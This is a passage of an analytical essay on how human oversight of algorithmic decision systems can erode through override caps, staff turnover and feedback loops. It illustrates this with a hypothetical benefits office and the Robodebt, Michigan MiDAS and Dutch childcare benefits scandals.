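*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) also found that overrides reduced profit overall at a car spare parts retailer, but that merchants did better than the data-driven tool on products whose sales were still growing. Perhaps the tool had too little sales history for these products, while the merchants knew why customers wanted them. If so, people's objections are most useful in new kinds of cases, such as a benefits claim from someone whose type of work didn't exist when the office bought its system.

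### How shared advice weakens a group

Judging people one at a time also misses what they contribute as a group. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* that advice from an AI made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike. People lost some of their "unique human knowledge", the things they knew and the AI did not. In simulations based on the experiments, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

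A group can become less accurate even as each of its members becomes more accurate. Suppose five reviewers vote on a file. If each is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. Then suppose AI advice makes each of them right 80% of the time, but they all make the same mistakes. The majority is now right only 80% of the time, because no reviewer's vote can correct another's.

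Reviewers in the benefits office give one another second opinions, though they don't usually vote on files. If everyone leans on the same system, a second reviewer will tend to repeat the first one's mistake. So an objector's value depends partly on what her colleagues would miss. Someone who used to pick fruit may be worth keeping for her knowledge of seasonal work, even if she is no better than average on other files. Fügener and colleagues suggest giving people different, personalized AI advice, which helped both individuals and groups in their tests.

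### Three reviewers and a cap on overrides

Suppose the benefits system makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 cases. Three reviewers each check 1,000 cases:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 5 | 50 − 15 + 5 = 40 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 70 | 50 − 30 + 70 = 90 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The office now dismisses anyone who overrides more than 1% of cases. A and B both exceed that limit, so the office loses its best reviewer along with its worst. If it instead judged reviewers by how often their overrides are right, it would keep A (75%) and dismiss B (30%).

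The cap still improves this office, because the three reviewers left an average of 60 mistakes per 1,000 cases and C alone leaves 50. A leaves ten fewer mistakes than C and B leaves 40 more, so the cap makes decisions worse only if reviewers like A outnumber reviewers like B by more than four to one. The hiring and bail studies suggest that the ratio is far lower in many workplaces. The accuracy rule keeps A and C, who leave an average of 45 mistakes, and it does better than the cap in any office that has reviewers like A.

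A cap on overrides does less damage if the people it limits stay. If A could make only ten overrides, she would presumably choose the ten she was surest about. If nine were right, she would leave 42 mistakes, hardly more than before. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work in which capping exceptions is sometimes the best policy. naviHealth's 1% target was harsher, since former employees said they could lose their jobs for missing it.

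B is poor at deciding files but quite good at spotting which ones need a second look. Of the files B disputes, 30% contain a mistake, compared with 5% of all files. If B only flagged files and a second reviewer decided them all correctly, the office would fix 30 mistakes without adding any, leaving 20. That is better than A does alone, but it takes a second person's time, and nobody decides every file correctly.

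The case for overriding weakens as the system improves. A corrects 30% of the system's mistakes and wrongly overrides about 0.5% of its right answers. If those rates stayed the same while the system's error rate fell from 5% to below about 1.7%, A would introduce more errors than she corrected unless she became more selective.

### Why accuracy is hard to score

The office can apply an accuracy rule only if it knows who was right, and often nobody finds out. A judge never learns how a defendant she jailed would have behaved if released. When *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* allowed for every way the jailed defendants might have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

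The economists could narrow this down because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves when free. The economists drew a line through the results of stricter and more lenient judges to estimate what would happen if a court released the entire group. They repeated this at different risk scores to work out how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

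Even then, the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to be reliable. The method can show that about 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but not which ones for certain, so a court that wanted to keep its best objectors would still have to guess who they were.

The benefits office would have the same problem if it scored only the outcomes it could see. Suppose all 50 of the system's mistakes are wrongful refusals, and every override grants a payment. Auditors who check only payments will find five mistakes by A, 70 by B and none by C, so C, who never overrode the system, gets the best score. A's 15 corrections look like ordinary payments, and C's 50 wrongful refusals stay hidden unless the applicants appeal.

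The office could avoid this by having someone re-examine a random sample of refusals as well. That is easier than in the bail court, because whether an applicant qualified usually depends on facts that already exist. But the small number of disputed files would still be a problem. A reviewer who guessed at random on 20 disputed files would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so among 100 such reviewers, about two would probably look as good as A.

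Some objectors accept a prediction but disagree with the decision based on it. The economists in the bail study could score judges because the law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But judges may pursue several aims when sentencing, and an algorithm that predicts reoffending addresses only one. Green makes a similar point about public services, where policies often have vague or conflicting goals and officials need some freedom to weigh them in each case. A hotline worker in Allegheny County might trust a high risk score and still decide against an investigation because the county had just completed one.

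An objection may also concern the law. Suppose a reviewer believes the law requires the office to count seasonal earnings month by month, while the system spreads them over the year. If the office's answer key also spreads them, all her overrides on this point will count as wrong, and an accuracy rule would remove the only person who noticed the possible error. The office needs a lawyer's opinion on that objection, and perhaps eventually a court's.

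### Which filters do harm

Filtering people by how often they override the system is likely to help when the system is working properly and most overrides are mistakes, as in the hiring study. It becomes dangerous when the system breaks or is used on cases it wasn't built for, because the people who would have noticed may already be gone. Pressure that makes overriding risky can also suppress sound decisions, as it apparently did among judges facing an election.

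Filtering by attitude is harder to assess, because an employer that dismisses AI skeptics without testing them may lose more people like B than like A, or the reverse. Voluntary departures are probably worse if Hirschman was right about who leaves first.

The Zalando experiments suggest filtering overrides instead of people. A manager with one good idea in ten can then still contribute it, and the company can reverse the policy within a day if it is wrong. But Zalando ranked the overrides with its own forecasts. If the benefits office used its system to judge objections to that system, it would tend to block the ones that exposed a fault.

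Driving out people who report faults probably does the most harm. B's 70 bad overrides damage 70 decisions, and a second reviewer can catch them. If the office gets rid of the one reviewer who has worked out that the system misreads seasonal earnings, the mistake will continue in thousands of files, and her colleagues' override scores won't show that anything is missing.

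## Whether oversight erodes over time

Losing the one reviewer who understands a fault matters less if the office soon hires or trains another. Premise 5 is that organizations lose such reviewers faster than they replace them. No published study seems to have measured both rates in the same organization. A simple model with assumed numbers can show how fast turnover alone could erode oversight, and three government scandals show how long a faulty system can last.

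### A model of staff turnover

Let x be the share of objectors among the reviewers. Each year, a fraction a of the objectors leave, and so does a fraction b of everyone else. The office fills every vacancy, and a share q of the new reviewers are objectors. Next year's share of objectors is then

(1 − a)x + q[ax + b(1 − x)].

The first term counts the objectors who stay, and the second counts those among the replacements. If the rates never change, the share eventually settles at

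qb / [a(1 − q) + qb],

wherever it started.

Suppose 30 of the benefits office's 100 reviewers are objectors. Each year 25% of objectors leave, compared with 10% of the others, and 15% of new recruits are objectors. In the first year the office loses 7.5 objectors on average and hires about two. The table compares this with two milder cases. It also gives the chance that a panel of three reviewers, picked at random to hear a complaint, includes at least one objector, which is 66% at the start.

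| Assumptions | Objectors after 5 years | Objectors in the long run | Panels with an objector after 5 years | Panels with an objector in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectors leave faster and recruits object less | 13% | 6.6% | 34% | 18.5% |
| Objectors leave faster, but 30% of recruits are objectors | 20% | 15% | 48% | 38% |
| Everyone leaves at 10%, but recruits object less | 24% | 15% | 56% | 39% |

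Hiring alone can halve the share of objectors, even if nobody leaves because of the system, though it takes longer. In the first case, the office's overall turnover also falls, from 14.5% a year to about 12% after five years, because fewer of the people likely to leave are still there. A manager could mistake this drop for better morale.

In this model, the share of objectors recovers more slowly than it fell. Suppose that after five years the office stops driving objectors away, so that everyone leaves at 10% a year, and goes back to hiring 30% objectors. Five years later the share has risen only from 13% to 20%, and reaching 25% takes about 12 years from the change. Recovery is slower because objectors had been leaving at 25% a year, while vacancies for new ones now open at 10% a year. To recover faster, the office would have to create extra posts or hire a higher proportion of objectors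 than it did originally.

All of these rates are assumptions. Hirschman and Schneider give reasons to expect objectors to leave faster and recruits to fit in, but no figures for offices like this one. The rates could also change over time. The objectors who remain after five years may be the ones most attached to the job, in which case fewer would leave each year, or they may feel isolated and leave sooner. The model also treats people as fixed types, although much of the evidence on silence and deference is about people who changed while staying in the same job.

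### Reading a falling override rate

Suppose objectors override 20% of files and other reviewers override 5%. If objectors start as 30% of reviewers, the office overrides 9.5% of files. If turnover alone cuts their share to about 13% after five years, the override rate falls to about 7%. If the actual rate has fallen to 4% by then, turnover explains about 2.5 points of the drop. Assuming the office still gets the same mix of files, the other 3 points must come from changes in reviewers' behavior or improvements to the system.

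Seeing only the drop to 7%, the office couldn't tell which of these had happened. In the next table, the system starts out wrong in 15% of cases. Objectors correct 80% of its mistakes and other reviewers correct 25%. (It has to be wrong in more than 10% of cases for people who override 20% of them to be right more than half the time.)

| What changed over five years | Override rate | Planted errors caught by all staff | Planted errors caught by each reviewer who stayed |
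|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 42% | Same as before |
| Staff turnover | 7% | 32% | Same as before |
| Everyone overrides about a quarter less often | 7% | 30% | Fewer |
| The system's error rate falls to about 8% | 7% | 42% | Same as before |

The office can use a seeded-error test to identify the case with the better system, in which staff still catch 42% of the planted errors. They catch 32% in the turnover case and 30% in the changed-behavior case, which is too close to tell the two apart reliably, so the office should also compare each reviewer with her own earlier results. Comparing the people who stayed with the whole original staff would again confuse turnover with changed behavior, because about 48 of the original 100 would still be there after five years, but only seven of the 30 objectors.

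### Running a seeded-error test

The office could take closed files for which independent experts have established the correct outcome, attach wrong recommendations to some and correct ones to others, and put them in the ordinary queue. Someone would have to stop the resulting decisions from reaching real applicants.

If a reviewer gets 20 planted errors a year and catches 40% of them, her catch rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so it is a poor measure of her performance. For the 48 long-serving reviewers together, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the office can learn whether its staff are noticing less without grading anybody. This should also make reviewers less afraid of the test.

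Airports have done something similar for decades. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Screeners are looking for threats and have no recommendation to overrule, but the practice shows that an organization can plant errors in live work year after year.

People are also more likely to notice something when it appears often. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An office that plants many errors will therefore overestimate how many its reviewers catch on a normal day. It should plant few, and keep the number the same every year so the results stay comparable.

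People can check a system less once it has performed well. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a laboratory study in which a system that helped people diagnose faults worked well at first and then gave faulty recommendations. Every participant checked it too little, at least to some extent. A test of oversight in the week the system arrives may therefore give a better result than the same test a year later.

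The test covers only mistakes the office knows about. If nobody has realized that the system misreads seasonal earnings, the office won't plant that error. An office also needs fault reports and outside appeals.

### The feedback loop

Erosion could speed itself up. Suppose the director sees that overrides have fallen from 9.5% to 7%, concludes that the system has become more reliable, and cuts the number of reviewers by a quarter. Each remaining reviewer now has a third more files and less time for each, so they catch fewer errors and the override rate falls again. The lower rate in the next annual report makes the case for letting the system settle simple refusals alone look even stronger. If it does, reviewers get less practice, and new reviewers may never learn to do the work by hand.

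Each of these decisions would be sensible if the system really had improved. The loop depends on the director not knowing the system's error rate, and re-examining a few hundred random files each year would reveal that rate. A visible mistake could also reverse the loop, since people who see an algorithm fail tend to trust it less.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how oversight could erode with more capable systems. If AI appears to make decisions better or more cheaply than people do, institutions will come under pressure to use it more. Its work and audit trails may then become too difficult for people to check alone, so institutions turn to AI auditors. The paper offers this as an illustration, without claiming how likely it is. AI auditors might improve oversight, because they can check every file and don't resign. But they will miss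 the first system's errors if they share its blind spots.

Official inquiries and audits have examined three long-running cases in detail. All three systems are older than today's AI. Two mainly applied fixed rules, and the third combined strict rules with a risk score.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. A computer compared the income people had reported with the tax office's records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the computer spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Someone who earned $13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, even in the fortnights with no income, and the system would demand some of the benefits back. This is almost the same mistake as the benefits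 office's misreading of seasonal earnings.

Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by contacting the person and, where necessary, the employer. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the new scheme aimed to reduce human involvement and preferably remove it. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week.

Officials objected to the robodebt scheme before it started. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which assesses income fortnight by fortnight. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists several officials who raised the same problem, including one who called the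 proposal "flawed". They were right, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed.

What happened to the objectors varied widely. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, emailed her concerns about averaging in January 2015. She stayed, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that in 2017 she intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. Counting departures would not capture this change.

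In 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and then more senior managers that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". In January 2017, Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, assured staff that the department had not changed how it calculated debts. Taylor wrote back that Campbell was being misled, The Canberra Times reports. The royal commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns. Taylor later received a national honor for her efforts.

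Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubts about the scheme's legality from early 2017, but the department refused her request for outside legal advice. In 2018 a more senior official requested it, and a law firm's draft confirmed that averaging was unlawful. According to a summary of the royal commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Lumley kept asking what had happened to the draft. The department paid for it but never had it finalized, and the scheme continued to raise debts for more than a year.

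Anonymous submissions to the royal commission describe nearly every process in this argument. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes one former employee who resigned because the work was hurting people and another who claims the agency fired them for speaking out. A third says that a colleague who called the idea illegal was not invited to later meetings. A fourth "stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong". Nobody tested these accounts, and the royal commission cautioned that the staff evidence it received may not reflect everyone's experience. The accounts also don't show how common any of these processes was.

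Staffing on the scheme grew instead of following the feedback loop, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of people to deal with inquiries. The government didn't want more permanent public servants, so many came on short contracts or, from 2018, through labor-hire firms. These newcomers had less job security and probably knew less about how staff had checked debts before.

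People did take a lack of corrections as proof of accuracy, which is the loop's first step. The department reported that about 80% of the notices sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and denied that the other 20% were errors. But the 80% included people who had never answered and whose debts came from averaging. In the next version of the scheme, about 48% of people who received a notice ended up with no debt. The rise from 20% may reflect extra help from staff or a different group of people.

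The government, however, planned from the start for Robodebt to run largely without people, and twice extended it to cover more years before anyone had properly evaluated it, so its authority never depended on a good record.

SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants breached their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell's 12 breaches included creating a culture that kept staff from properly raising problems. The anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Campbell, according to Information Age.

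### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling the state's unemployment claims in 2013. It compared records, decided that people had committed fraud, and demanded the money back with penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of those cases found 93% were wrong. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that one cause was a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

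Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that, in the state's later and larger review, 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of 22,589 findings in which a person had some involvement. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much people helped. But about 10,000 false accusations still got through when a person was involved.

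Little is publicly known about objectors among the agency's staff. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. If so, the agency removed most of the people who could have objected to a particular finding, regardless of their opinion of the system. This isn't strictly filtering, but it could weaken oversight just as much.

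Michigan automated its fraud findings for less than two years. After complaints from claimants, lawyers and the press, the state returned the decisions to its staff in August 2015. In January 2017 a court order and a new law required human verification (Associated Press, 2017). Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement between the state and about 3,000 of them.

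Michigan also brought in a prominent objector from outside. In June 2019 the new governor made Gray the agency's director, according to Bridge Michigan. This appointment is the opposite of what the filtering claim predicts, but Gray resigned in 2020, so the effect of such appointments may not last.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more childcare benefit than they owed. A family could lose its whole benefit for the year over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 the administration also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and an official checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model counted not being Dutch as a risk factor. It also reports that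 the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, so although they could overrule the suspicion, they didn't know what they had to disprove.

The model was only part of the problem. The best-known group of families came under suspicion through an investigation of their childminding agency. Much of the hardship resulted from the all-or-nothing rule, which people applied and courts upheld.

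The best-known internal objector is Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration. In March 2017 she wrote a memo saying that the administration had acted wrongly towards these families and should compensate them. Managers didn't follow her advice and, by her account, sidelined her from the matter afterwards. The memo became public only in 2020. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

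The tax administration also lost many experienced staff in 2016, when far more people than expected accepted an offer of voluntary redundancy. The offer covered the whole organization and was unrelated to the risk model. No figures show whether objectors were more likely to accept it.

A lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws did the most to expose the scandal. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the strict interpretation it had supported for years. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

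### What stops a faulty system

In all three cases, pressure from outside did more to end the practice than objections from inside, but the outside checks varied in strength.

Appeals led to corrections in individual cases more readily than to changes in the system. Members of Australia's administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled that income averaging could not prove a Robodebt debt. The department recalculated those people's debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In the benefits office, a successful appeal would improve oversight only if someone asked how many other files contained the same mistake.

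Official watchdogs can also make things worse. Australia's Ombudsman questioned whether Robodebt was lawful, but accepted the departments' assurances and reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the legislation. Ministers then cited the report to rebut critics. This is also a feedback loop, based on a favorable audit instead of a low override rate. Auditors can also push an agency to make more accusations if they look only for money wrongly paid out. Before Michigan adopted MiDAS, the state auditor had found that the unemployment agency was missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties, which Carr lists among the pressures that led to the system.

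Journalists and unions could spread information but had little power to force anyone to act. By January 2017, Australian newspapers were full of stories about Robodebt's victims. The minister responded by improving parts of the process, and a person now had to take a step before the system applied averaging, but the averaging continued. The public servants' union passed on its members' concerns in open letters and formal correspondence but got little meaningful response.

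Courts were the most effective check, though they were slow. Two people challenged their Robodebt debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first person's debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on income averaging. But the cases forced the government to ask its senior lawyers, who advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than three years after the full launch and five years after its lawyers' first warning. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people. But the Dutch courts helped to keep the strict rule in place until 2019.

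Organizations sometimes correct themselves much sooner. The Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew its claims tool about four months after an analyst reported that it didn't work. Faults that are fixed this quickly, or never discovered, seldom lead to a public inquiry, so the three scandals can't show how often oversight fails or how long a typical fault lasts.

They also had an unusual advantage, because all three systems demanded money from people who often knew they didn't owe it. Someone wrongly refused benefits may assume the refusal is correct, so fewer people would complain and the fault could last longer.

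It isn't clear whether scandals restore oversight inside an organization. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, time in frontline roles for senior managers, and a body to audit automated decisions. The agency that succeeded Human Services says it has trained staff to escalate problems and now uses fewer labor-hire workers. Neither Australia nor Michigan appears to have published a test of whether reviewers now catch more errors.

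### What long-term data exist

The best long series on overrides comes from Kentucky, and it is evidence against steady erosion. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) followed the state's bail decisions for several years after the 2011 law. Judges changed their decisions sharply at first, then drifted back towards their old habits and overrode the recommendation more often. But judges have secure jobs and considerable independence, which most reviewers lack.

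In the customer-support study, by contrast, reluctant agents came to accept the AI's suggestions within months. The colonoscopy studies were also short, and their results conflicted. None of these studies planted errors or recorded whether objectors were more likely to leave.

Testing premise 5 requires four records for each reviewer: their overrides, their results on planted errors, the faults they reported, and when and why they left. No published data set appears to combine all four. Airports have their screeners' results on planted errors, and naviHealth's employment files may contain something like the records of overrides and departures.

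One office would probably be too small for such a study. If 25% of 30 objectors left in a year, compared with 10% of 70 other reviewers, the difference would be about 1.7 times its standard error and could be due to chance. Researchers would need several offices or several years of records. They would also have to identify the objectors before deployment, because afterwards some would already have left or stopped voicing their objections.
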